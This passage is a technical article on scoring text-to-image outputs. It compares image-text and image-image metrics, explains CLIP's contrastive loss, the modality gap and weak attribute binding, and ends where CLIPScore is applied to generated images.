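# Scoring generated images against reference images and against captions

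## What a generated image can be checked against

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the prompt steering each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield as many pictures as the user wants. People now make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

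Nobody can look through that many pictures, and developers would rather not pay a crowd of raters every time they compare a new version of a model with the old one, so researchers have built automatic scores. To judge whether a picture is correct, a score must compare it with something, and the two obvious choices are its prompt and a reference image, usually a real photograph that somebody takes as showing a correct answer. Any score that compares a generated image with its prompt is an image-text score, and any score that compares it with one or more reference images is an image-image score. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, 2024) also lists scores that use neither, such as predictors of how attractive people will find a picture. A beautiful picture of the wrong thing can do well on these.

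### Photographs that come with captions

Reference images mostly come from paired datasets, which are collections of photographs with written descriptions. The best known is Microsoft's COCO (Common Objects in Context). *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how its captions were made. Five paid online workers each wrote a sentence of at least eight words about every photograph, all of which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The collection grew to just over a million captions. A typical one is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building".

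To test an image generator, researchers use the caption from each of these pairs as the prompt and the photograph as the reference. For example, in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) picked one of the five captions at random as the prompt and had people rate the original photograph as well as the generated images. The order matters because the caption is a partial description written after the photograph was taken, and the photographer was never trying to match it.

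Other test sets contain only prompts. *EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, separates datasets with real images, such as COCO, from prompt-only sets, such as PartiPrompts, which has 1,600 prompts. Newer benchmarks tend to be prompt-only. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the plain descriptions in caption datasets too simple for today's generators and use 4,000 prompts of their own, in Chinese and English. Most prompts of this kind have no matching photograph, so a generated image cannot be scored for correctness by comparing it with a reference image.

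### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many scores of both kinds begin by turning their inputs into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network computes from an image or a text. Training shapes the network so that inputs with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, then measures how nearly the directions agree:

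cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths.

Suppose a network gave every image two numbers, and a photograph got (4, 3). A generated image at (3, 4) has a cosine similarity to the photograph of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An image at (8, 6) gets 1, since its vector is twice as long but points the same way. An image at (−3, 4) gets 0, because its vector is at a right angle to the photograph's. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single one seldom means anything a person could name, but the arithmetic is the same.

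Comparing two images by their embeddings takes one network, but comparing an image with a sentence takes two networks whose embeddings are in the same space. The usual choice is CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

### Checking a score against people

A score is useful only if it agrees with human judgement, so researchers compare scores with human ratings. For *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a test set of 1,600 prompts from professional designers, three raters per image answered "How well does the image match the description?" on a scale from 1 ("Does not match at all") to 5 ("Matches exactly"). For each of 2,000 prompts, Liang and colleagues instead showed experts two images from different models side by side and asked which fitted the prompt better, allowing ties.

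Human correlation is the general name for how closely a score follows such ratings. Say that five images have average ratings of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that a score gives them 0.34, 0.31, 0.33, 0.29 and 0.20. The score has the second and third images the wrong way round. Spearman's correlation looks only at ranks. Where there are no ties, its formula, which *CLPIPS* (2026) applies to image similarity, is

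ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

with d the difference between an image's two ranks and n the number of images. Here two images are off by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line; for these five images it is 0.85. If the worst image's score dropped from 0.20 to 0.10, Spearman's figure would stay at 0.9 and Pearson's would fall to 0.80. Pairwise agreement is the simplest of the three. Five images make ten pairs, and the score puts the right image ahead in nine.

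*GenAI-Bench* reports Pearson's correlation but adds a pairwise accuracy measure that also counts ties, because Pearson's correlation assumes a linear relationship and ties are common on a five-point scale.

A score may rank models well and still be a poor judge of single images. Liang and colleagues checked VQAScore, an image-text score based on a model's answer to whether the image shows the prompt. Its choice between two images matched the experts' 65% of the time. When they averaged its scores over all the prompts and ranked 16 models, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.87. Averaging presumably cancels out many of the errors on single images.

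How closely a score matches human ratings also depends on the kind of prompt. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of 2,400 images. One score, based on a question-answering model's answers to questions about each object and its attributes, had a Spearman correlation with the human ratings of 0.77 on prompts about colour and 0.30 on prompts about positions in three-dimensional space.

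Human ratings are also less reliable than they look. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation and found that only 20 included any human evaluation. None of those 20 reported how well the raters agreed. In their own pilot, agreement on how well images matched their captions was 0.07 with ordinary rating labels (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give). With more specific wording it rose to 0.26, which is still low. The three raters in *GenAI-Bench* reached 0.72 on images.

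Even when raters agree well, the way their ratings are averaged can change the result. In *SANEval* (2026), four people rated 500 images with an alpha of 0.848. The benchmark's score had a Pearson correlation of 0.222 with their average rating when that average was rounded to a whole number, and 0.104 when it was not. A difference of 0.1 between two published correlations may therefore mean very little unless both come from the same ratings, handled in the same way.

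Image-text scores are meant to match people's judgments of how well a picture fits its description, while image-image scores are meant to match their judgments of how closely it resembles a reference image. In *CLPIPS*, for example, people ranked ten generated images by their similarity to a target image. The two kinds of judgment may not rank pictures in the same order.

### A dog on a sofa

Take the caption "a dog on a sofa" and the photograph it describes. (COCO would have wanted eight words, but the short version will do.) In the photograph a brown terrier lies on a grey sofa under a window, with a lamp to one side and a striped cushion behind it. Now compare three candidate images:

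- a sharp picture of a black Labrador on a green sofa in some other room
- a near copy of the photograph, with the same sofa, window, lamp and cushion, but with a cat where the terrier was
- the photograph itself, blurred

An image-text score should rank the Labrador first because the image contains everything in the prompt. The blurred copy should rank close behind as long as the terrier is recognisable, because the prompt doesn't specify sharpness. The cat should rank last because it is the wrong animal, and the animal is half of what the prompt names.

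An image-image score should put the Labrador last because the dog, the sofa, the room and the camera angle all differ from the photograph. The cat picture and the blurred copy should both score high, and their order depends on how the score compares images. A pixel-by-pixel score weighs the blur's small changes at every edge against the cat's large change in one patch. With an embedding that mostly tracks what a picture shows, the change of animal might lower the score more than the blur does.

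| Image | Agreement with "a dog on a sofa" | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador on a green sofa | highest | lowest |
| Same room, cat instead of terrier | lowest | high |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | nearly as high as the Labrador | high |

The Spearman correlation between the two orderings is −0.5 if the blurred copy scores higher than the cat on similarity, and −1 if it scores lower. Raters' orderings would presumably differ in the same way, depending on which question they were asked. Each score could match human answers to its own question perfectly, and the two scores would still rank these three pictures differently.

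### Why the two comparisons pull apart

A caption leaves most of an image undetermined. If the caption is "a dog on a sofa", the breed of the dog, the colour of the sofa, the light, the angle and the rest of the room can all vary, and every combination is correct. An image of a Labrador can therefore match the caption but score low on similarity to a reference image that shows a different breed.

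Each caption in COCO is officially paired with one photograph. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) took 1,332 of these captions, had five matching models propose more photographs from the same collection, and asked people whether the captions fitted. On average, a caption fitted 8.5 photographs, and the official pairs covered only about 14% of the matches that people confirmed. Even 8.5 is probably an undercount, because people saw only the top few proposals from each model and all the photographs came from one modest collection. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) had already found the same fault in image search tests, which count only one photograph as correct for a caption such as "There is a green clock in the street," even when others also fit.

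A handful of references cannot cover all the good outputs for an open-ended task, whether or not the output is an image. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) gives this as a reason for the growing interest in reference-free evaluation, which needs no model answer.

The cat does well on similarity for a different reason. A photograph contains many details that its caption leaves out. Chen and colleagues told their caption writers to describe the important parts of the scene and omit unimportant details, so the lamp and the cushion were unlikely to appear in the caption. Writers also vary in which words they use. Nearly all of them write "elephant" when a photograph shows one, but they use adjectives like "bright" inconsistently. The generator gets only the caption, but an image-image score also counts the lamp, the cushion and the window,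 which the generator can match only by luck or because the photograph was in its training data.

It would be wrong to conclude that the extra content is only noise. A photograph also carries things that the caption writer took for granted, such as how fabric folds and how many legs a dog has. In their pilot, Otani and colleagues had people rate pictures from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, next to real COCO photographs. With the most reliable group of raters, the generated pictures scored 4.18 out of 5 for matching the caption, against 4.81 for the photographs. For looking like a real photograph they scored 2.65 against 4.58. Stable Diffusion was by that measure not far behind on what the captions asked for, and a long way behind on what they left unsaid. (The photographs did not get full marks for matching their own captions, either.)

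### One name for two scores

Papers do not always make clear which comparison they ran. CLIPScore usually means the rescaled cosine similarity between a generated image and its prompt in CLIP's embedding space, but some papers also use the name for the similarity between two images. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MMCIG*, generated cover pictures for news articles from short summaries and reported two CLIPScores, one against the summary and one against the article's real photograph. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 31.5 on the first and 64.2 on the second. After further training on one of their datasets, the first score fell to 31.2 and the second rose to 65.1, so whether the training helped depends on which comparison is used. The changes are small, but the two scores also moved in opposite directions when the summaries came from either of two language models.

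Image-image and image-text CLIP scores are also not on a common scale. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a single function that accepts images or text as either input. In its examples, two images of random noise score 99 against each other, while random noise scores 24 against "a photo of a cat". An image-image score of 64 therefore doesn't indicate a better match than an image-text score of 31. Separate names help avoid this confusion. CLIP-T is the similarity between a generated image and its prompt, and CLIP-I is the similarity between a generated image and a reference image.

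## How images and text come to share one embedding space

CLIP-T and CLIP-I are both cosine similarities between CLIP embeddings, so their meaning depends on how OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks. The training used 400 million images with their captions and a contrastive loss, which is low when an image's embedding is closer to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions. The loss has no term for the similarity between two images, which CLIP-I measures. Image and text embeddings also end up in separate regions of the space, so the two scores are on different scales.

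### Contrastive training

At each training step the networks process a batch of N image-caption pairs, one network taking the images and the other the captions. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives N² numbers. With three pairs they might be:

| | "a dog on a sofa" | "a bus by a tower" | "an elephant in a river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
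| Bus photograph | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Elephant photograph | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The diagonal holds the true pairs. Training raises each diagonal number relative to the others in its row and column. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine between image i and caption j. The loss for the rows is

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

and the loss for the columns swaps the two indices in the bottom sum:

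L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

CLIP's loss is the average of the two. The fraction in the brackets works like the probability that the right caption is chosen. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect this fraction. CLIP's training used a value of about 0.01, so for the dog photograph the three exponents are 30, 22 and 24, the right caption takes 99.7% of the total, and the loss is close to zero. At τ = 1 the exponents would be 0.30, 0.22 and 0.24, and the right caption would take 35%, barely more than a random guess among three.

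The loss depends only on the differences between the similarities in the table. Adding 0.6 to every similarity would multiply the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same factor, which cancels out. A matching pair at 0.30 can therefore give the same loss as one at 0.90, as long as the mismatched pairs score lower by the same margins. Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, found that in OpenAI's CLIP the average cosine similarity between a web image and its own caption is only about 0.22.

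Neither formula compares two images with each other. Chung and Kim (2026) make this point in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* using the gradient, the direction in which training moves an embedding. For an image embedding, the gradient is a weighted sum of caption embeddings. Other images in the batch can change the weights, but their embeddings are not part of the sum. Two dog photographs end up near each other largely because training moves both towards captions about dogs.

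SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, replaces the fractions with a yes-or-no decision about each image-caption pair, and it has no image-image term either. SLIP, another variant, adds one that pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same picture.

### The modality gap

Image embeddings cluster in one region of the shared space and text embeddings in another, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" are not embedded close together. The distance between the two clusters is called the modality gap.

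The separation between images and texts is usually measured as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Every embedding has length 1, so the largest possible distance is 2. On COCO photographs and captions, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, measured 0.82 for CLIP and 1.05 for SigLIP. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that, across 23 combinations of model and dataset, a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the averages. An embedding's position along that direction was enough to tell images from texts without error.

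A toy version of the space shows what this does to scores. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) treats the gap as a constant vector at right angles to the content that images and texts share, and the toy does the same. It reserves one coordinate for the gap and leaves the rest for content:

image = (a, √(1−a²) u)  text = (−a, √(1−a²) v)

Here u and v are vectors of length 1 that stand for what the image shows and what the text describes. Multiplying out gives

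image · text = −a² + (1−a²)(u · v)

image · other image = a² + (1−a²)(u · u′)

When a² = 0.3, a text that matches the image perfectly (u · v = 1) scores −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.40. An unrelated image with u · u′ = 0.2 scores higher, at 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44.

| Similarity of content | Score against a text (CLIP-T) | Score against an image (CLIP-I) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.44 |
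| 0.0 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

For the same content, CLIP-I is always 0.6 higher than CLIP-T, but each score still ranks the candidates correctly on its own. Such an offset would explain the gap between the two CLIPScores in *MMCIG*.

With a² = 0.3, the two averages lie about 1.1 apart if the content parts cancel out, which is near SigLIP's measured gap. CLIP's smaller gap of 0.82 would make the difference between the columns about 0.34. Real captions are also far from perfect matches. If a typical true pair scores 0.22, any image with a content similarity above roughly 0.06 would score higher than the caption in a toy space with CLIP's gap.

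The toy example puts all texts at exactly −a, but real texts vary in their position along the gap direction. Sharma and Saxena write the cosine as a content part plus a product, βₓβₜ, where βₓ and βₜ are the image's and text's positions along that direction. Since βₜ differs from text to text, the product favours some captions over others for reasons that may have little to do with the picture. When the researchers subtracted the average image position along this direction before classifying photographs, 27% of the predictions changed. Some of the changes corrected errors, but accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. So the gap direction carries some useful information as well as the offset between images and texts.

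### Causes of the gap and attempts to close it

Researchers still disagree about why the gap forms. Weixin Liang and colleagues, who described it in 2022, traced it to the start of training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks have different cones, which contrastive training then fails to bring together. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews later experiments, which suggest that neither the starting weights nor the differences between images and text as data cause the gap. No gap appeared in those experiments when the space had few dimensions. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also treats the training dynamics as the root cause. The loss can settle at a point where true pairs match better than mismatched ones but remain far apart, as in the table of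 three photographs above.

Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an imbalance of information causes the modality gap: one caption suits many images, so its embedding cannot match all of theirs. Another possible cause is dimensionality collapse, in which image embeddings and text embeddings each vary along only a few directions. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) mentions both and concludes that a clear explanation "remains elusive".

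Experiments that change one thing at a time say more than the rival accounts do. Eslami and de Melo trained several models from scratch on the same 12 million web images and captions, so the imbalance of information stayed fixed. In an ordinary CLIP the average cosine of true pairs was between 0.38 and 0.47, depending on the test set. When images and texts passed through one shared network instead of two, it rose to between 0.54 and 0.62. A further loss term that pushes dissimilar images apart brought it to between 0.62 and 0.67. The imbalance may well contribute, but it can't be the whole cause. (The ordinary CLIP in this experiment also gave much higher cosines than the 0.22 of OpenAI's model, so even CLIP-T values from two different CLIPs are not on one scale.)

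The final model, AlignCLIP, also performed somewhat better. It recognised 32.8% of ImageNet photographs without task-specific training, against 31.4% for the ordinary model, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, was 36.5%, against 28.1%. Sharing the network without the extra term also reduced the gap, but it lowered accuracy on the similar CIFAR-10 set from 61.5% to 56.9%.

Other recent embedding models also aim for a smaller gap. *Generalized Contrastive Learning for Universal Multimodal Retrieval* (2025) describes a training method for search over images, texts and documents that mix the two. Applied to VISTA, an existing search model with a large gap, the method raised the cosine similarity between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. VLM2Vec uses a large vision-language model, which accepts images and text together, to embed both. This removes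 the two separate starting points in the 2022 account.

A smaller gap does not by itself make a better embedding space. Mistretta and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at τ = 1, where a similarity difference of a few hundredths has little effect on the loss, so true pairs must score much higher than false ones. The gap fell from 0.82 to 0.007, but the model became much worse at finding similar images. It averaged 27.0 across five image-search datasets, compared with 39.3 for a copy fine-tuned at τ = 0.01. The average image embedding and the average caption embedding can coincide while each image is still far from its own caption. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* therefore warns that a gap of zero does not imply alignment.

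Correcting the embeddings after training gives equally uneven results. The fullest correction that Sharma and Saxena tried subtracts the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every text. In the toy space, the similarity that remains is exactly the similarity of content. In real models, the correction raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points and greatly improved searches over a mixed index of images and texts, where the gap otherwise sorts results by type before meaning. It slightly worsened ordinary text-to-image and image-to-text search. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examines another side effect, changes in how often a model predicts each class. Anyone who wants CLIP-I and CLIP-T on one scale could start by subtracting the averages, but would need to check the result against human ratings.

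### Whether CLIP's distances between images can be trusted

CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so it doesn't directly control the distances between images. Suppose two photographs each have a cosine of 0.22 with the caption "a dog", which puts both about 77 degrees away from it. Those two values alone allow any angle between the photographs from 0 to about 155 degrees, so their cosine could be anything from 1 down to about −0.9. Mistretta and colleagues argue that training therefore leaves distances between two images, or between two texts, uncalibrated, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment.

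They tested the idea by replacing image-image comparisons with text-image comparisons. For each query photograph, they searched for an invented word, a vector that matches no real word, so that the text embedding of "a photo of" plus that word was as close as possible to the photograph's embedding. They then used this text embedding instead of the photograph's to search for similar images. This substitution adds no information about the photograph, yet it improved average results over 15 datasets for all five models they tried, typically by two to three points out of 100. For the larger OpenAI model, the average rose from 52.0 to 55.3.

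The same trick made results worse when the task already compared images with texts. With the larger CLIP, accuracy at choosing the right label fell from 72.2% to 68.4%, so the invented words are not simply better embeddings. With SLIP, which has an image-image term, the trick gained almost nothing (35.1 to 35.3). This supports the misalignment account, but SLIP is an imperfect control because it was also worse at image search than the other models.

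Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that one caption leaves an image free to move, but many captions together do not. Let d be the number of entries in an embedding and J a choice of d texts. The rows of X_T[J] are the embeddings of those texts, the rows of X_I are the image embeddings, and S_inter[J] holds the cosines between the chosen texts and all the images. Then

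(1) S_inter[J] = X_T[J] X_Iᵀ

(2) X_Iᵀ = X_T[J]⁻¹ S_inter[J]

(3) S_intra = X_I X_Iᵀ

Equation 1 defines the cosines. Equation 2 solves for the image embeddings, and equation 3 multiplies them with each other to get every image-image cosine. (The paper's version of equation 2 omits the transpose on the left, which the matrix shapes require.) The text embeddings and the image-text cosines therefore fully determine the image-image cosines.

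The step from 1 to 2 needs an inverse, and the paper's condition is too weak to guarantee one. Herzog and Wang require the text embeddings to be unique unit vectors, but the step needs them to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) are different and have length 1, but they lie in one plane, so their matrix has no inverse. Images at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) have a cosine of −1 with each other, but both have a cosine of 0 with all three texts, so image-text data from those texts cannot distinguish the two images.

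This is easy to fix in principle, because millions of varied captions probably include d independent ones. But text embeddings cluster in one region and may hardly vary in some directions, which would turn small errors in the image-text cosines into large errors in the reconstructed image-image cosines. Herzog and Wang also give a version that needs no known text embeddings and instead uses the fact that every image embedding has length 1. With 512 entries per embedding, this version has 131,328 unknowns, so it needs at least that many images, and they must also be varied enough.

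The equations also take the image-text cosines as given and show that the distances between images follow from them. They don't show that those distances match what people would call similar. The experiments matter more for that question.

Mistretta and colleagues tested whether CLIP's distances between images are reliable. They took 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats and removed the few that CLIP confused when it compared them with the captions, so that a search by text was perfect. Then they searched with dog photographs as queries, reasoning that if the distances between images were reliable, every dog should rank above every cat. The mean average precision, which is 100 for a perfect order and about 50 for a random one, was only 83.1.

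Herzog and Wang ran the same kind of test on other networks, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone, so a missing image-image objective cannot affect them. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy at naming the animal when the model has one or sixteen labelled photographs of each animal.

| Model | Search by text | Search by photograph | One example each | Sixteen examples each |
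|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 87.1 | 84.2 | 99.7 |
| DINOv2 | not possible | 81.8 | 76.2 | 97.3 |
| DINOv3 | not possible | 84.3 | 80.2 | 97.8 |

CLIP did best in every column. All the models face the same ambiguity. A photograph of a dog on a lawn is similar to photographs of other dogs, but also to one of a cat on a lawn, and a single photograph doesn't show which similarity counts. The word "dog" resolves the ambiguity, and sixteen examples nearly do.

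Two further results support this reading. SigLIP 2 adds an image-image objective to SigLIP, but the spread of cosines within and between classes looks almost identical in the two models. Herzog and Wang also kept only the part of each image embedding that lies along the directions in which the embeddings of "a photo of" plus a class name vary most. This improved image search more than the invented words had: for the larger CLIP, the average rose from 53.7 to 61.3, compared with 57.0 with invented words. The step helps when the main object matters but hurts when the background does, as on a driving dataset where the task was to match the weather or the time of day.

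The paper says that its experiments do not, "strictly speaking," disprove the hypothesis, because they remove evidence for misalignment without proving its absence. The models also learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. Later in 2026, Sharma and Saxena still describe the question as contested.

The two sides differ less on scoring generated images than it seems. Both find that CLIP places some cats closer to a dog than other dogs, and that neither DINO nor an image-image loss fixes every problem. SLIP made the invented words unnecessary, but it did not perform well at search. If ambiguity is the cause, then CLIP-I is a general resemblance score, and a network working as intended would give a high score to the cat in the terrier's place. If misalignment is the cause, part of the score is also arbitrary, so u · u′ in my toy example would be noisy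 as well as broad.

### Which colour belongs to which object

A picture of an orange square and a blue triangle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and an orange triangle. To tell them apart, a model has to bind each colour to its object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP does this. They gave it an image of two objects with two captions, the correct one and one with the colours swapped, and counted how often the correct caption had the higher cosine similarity to the image. They used three sets of computer-generated images: CLEVR, which shows simple coloured solids, and PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, which show pairs of animals in unusual colours or textures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50%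 on PUG:SPARE.

People say that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, meaning that it captures which words appear but not how they are arranged. The contrastive loss is a likely reason. The rival captions in a batch come from other images and rarely contain the same words in a different arrangement, so a model that only checks which things are present will almost always pick the right caption.

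CLIP-T inherits this weakness. If the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the generator produces a blue cube and a red sphere, the score will be almost as high as for a correct image.

The image embeddings do contain the information, however. Koishigarina and colleagues froze CLIP and trained linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the entries of an embedding. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, in a scene with two objects. On combinations not seen in training, the image probes were right 96% of the time on CLEVR, 99% on PUG:SPAR and 95% on PUG:SPARE, compared with 12%, 25% and 12% for guessing. Probes on text embeddings were even more accurate.

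As a check, the researchers trained a network to list the colours in a CLEVR scene without assigning them to objects. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66%, so a long embedding alone does not guarantee a high score. Accuracy for images fell gradually from about 90% to about 60% as scenes grew to ten objects.

If both embeddings contain the bindings, the failure must come from how they line up. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and learned one matrix to multiply the text embeddings by, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing between the two captions rose to 94–97%. But a version trained on COCO lowered ImageNet accuracy from 56% to 46%, and on an earlier test that keeps whole pairings such as "brown cube" out of training, the method got only 1.29% right. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, offers an explanation.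 CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to a sum of representations of its objects, which is why probes work, but the rule that turns "brown" and "cube" into the representation of a brown cube is too complicated for the two networks to learn in the same way.

CLIP-I, which uses only image embeddings, can miss swapped colours even when a probe can detect them in those embeddings. A probe can use only the few directions that matter, while cosine similarity adds up all of them. Suppose the embedding of the correct picture is (0.995, 0.1) and that of the swapped picture is (0.995, −0.1). A probe that uses the second number separates them perfectly. But if the correct picture is the reference, the swapped one has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to it, and another correct picture from a slightly different angle could easily score lower.

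*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that, under certain idealised conditions, two images with swapped attributes have exactly the same embedding, and therefore a cosine of 1. The probes succeed, so the real CLIP does not meet those conditions exactly, but it could still be close enough to them for plain cosine to fail.

Chung and Kim directly tested plain cosine with 26 image networks. The query was a drawing of two shapes, for example a circle on the left and a square on the right. Of the four candidates, one had the same shapes in the same places, two had them swapped, and one had the same shape on both sides. The correct candidate shared no colours with the query, so matching colours could not help. The network's answer was the candidate with the highest cosine to the query, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

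| Network | Correct answers over 500 trials |
|---|---|
| CLIP, three sizes | 12.6% to 13.8% |
| SigLIP, two sizes | 12.8% |
| DINOv2, four sizes | 19.6% to 30.2% |
| Barlow Twins, the best of the 26 | 44.6% |

Barlow Twins is an image-only network whose loss discourages entries of the embedding from duplicating one another. Where CLIP scored below 25%, it ranked a wrong arrangement first more often than chance would. In an easier test, the researchers used the best possible cosine threshold to decide whether two drawings had the same arrangement. CLIP was right exactly 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while DINOv2 was right 71% to 75% of the time.

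The test is about which shape is in which place. Because the colours change on purpose, it doesn't show whether cosine similarity would separate a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere, and a network that is very sensitive to colour might do better on that task. It does show that two images can get a high image-image score even when their arrangements are reversed. DINOv2 often gave both the correct candidate and the wrong ones a cosine above 0.97.

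## Comparing the image with its prompt by embedding similarity

CLIP-T is the simplest image-text score. Papers report it as the cosine, as the cosine times 100, or as CLIPScore, which is the cosine times 2.5. A cosine of 0.30 can appear as 0.30, 30 or 0.75. With the same version of CLIP, all three rank images in the same order, so what follows applies to any of them.

### A score for captions

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the score to grade captions, not pictures. At the time, researchers usually tested a captioning program by comparing its sentence with several that people had written for the same photograph, often by counting shared words and phrases. That takes human captions for every photograph, and a good caption loses marks if it happens to use different words. Hessel and colleagues compared the caption with the photograph itself. For a caption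 embedding c and an image embedding v,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 mostly makes the numbers easier to read, by stretching cosines that ran from about 0 to about 0.4 to a range of roughly 0 to 1. In theory the score can reach 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes, but ordinary pairs score far lower. The floor at zero is a precaution, since Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine. They chose the factor for one version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) and warned that larger versions might have a different range. They also put "A photo depicts" in front of every caption, which slightly improved agreement with human judgments.

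RefCLIPScore brings human captions back in. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine with any caption r in a set R of human ones:

RefCLIPScore(c, R, v) = H(CLIPScore(c, v), max(maxᵣ cos(c, r), 0)), where H(x, y) = 2xy / (x + y)

A caption with a cosine of 0.30 to the photograph and 0.85 to the nearest human caption has a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a RefCLIPScore of 0.80. Because of the modality gap, cosines between an image and a text are much lower than cosines between two texts, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. Without CLIPScore's factor of 2.5, the RefCLIPScore would be 0.44, and the cosine to the photograph would dominate it.

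Both scores did well on plain descriptions. CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with expert ratings of 5,664 photograph-caption pairs (Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of items a score puts in the right and the wrong order). The best existing score that used human captions had 0.50, and RefCLIPScore reached 0.53. When one noun in a caption was swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore scored the original higher 87% of the time. CLIPScore did much worse on news captions, picking the one people preferred 65% of the time, against 93% for an older word-matching score, because a news caption often names things that no photograph can show, such as the club that was touring a flat.

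### Turning the score round

To grade an image generator, researchers use the same formula, with the prompt in place of the caption and the generated image in place of the photograph. They then compare images for a fixed prompt, but the 2021 evidence came only from comparing sentences for real pictures.

The score needs no reference image, so it works on any prompt, including those in the many test sets that contain only prompts. It also takes very little compute. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring four images for each of the 1,600 prompts in PartiPrompts would take under two minutes.

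When one of two human captions was wrong for the photograph, CLIPScore chose the right one 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it picked the one people preferred only 56.5% of the time, not much better than chance. The second result is a concern for grading images, because good generators now seldom draw the wrong subject altogether, so choosing between their images is probably more like choosing between two correct captions.

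Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, found something similar with images. They used 953 paintings that 12 generators had made from 73 prompts. Given a painting, nine versions of CLIP picked its prompt from the 73 between 87% and 90% of the time. Judging which of several paintings from the same prompt followed it best was harder. CLIP's similarities correlated with human ratings at only 0.38 to 0.44, while two people's ratings typically correlated at about 0.7.

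One prompt asked for a fight between two knights on horseback, and a generator drew only one knight. People marked the image down, but its similarity score stayed high, probably because the image still matched the word "knights" and included a horse. CLIP-T misses swapped colours in a similar way.

Images can also have defects that text can't, such as a six-fingered hand or a melted face. Asperti and colleagues used linear regression to try to predict people's ratings of such defects from CLIP's image embeddings, but it explained almost none of the variation. When they combined the similarity score with the human defect ratings, the correlation with people's judgments of prompt-following rose to nearly 0.5. So people marked these paintings down partly for defects that the score didn't detect.

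### Generated images that outscore real ones

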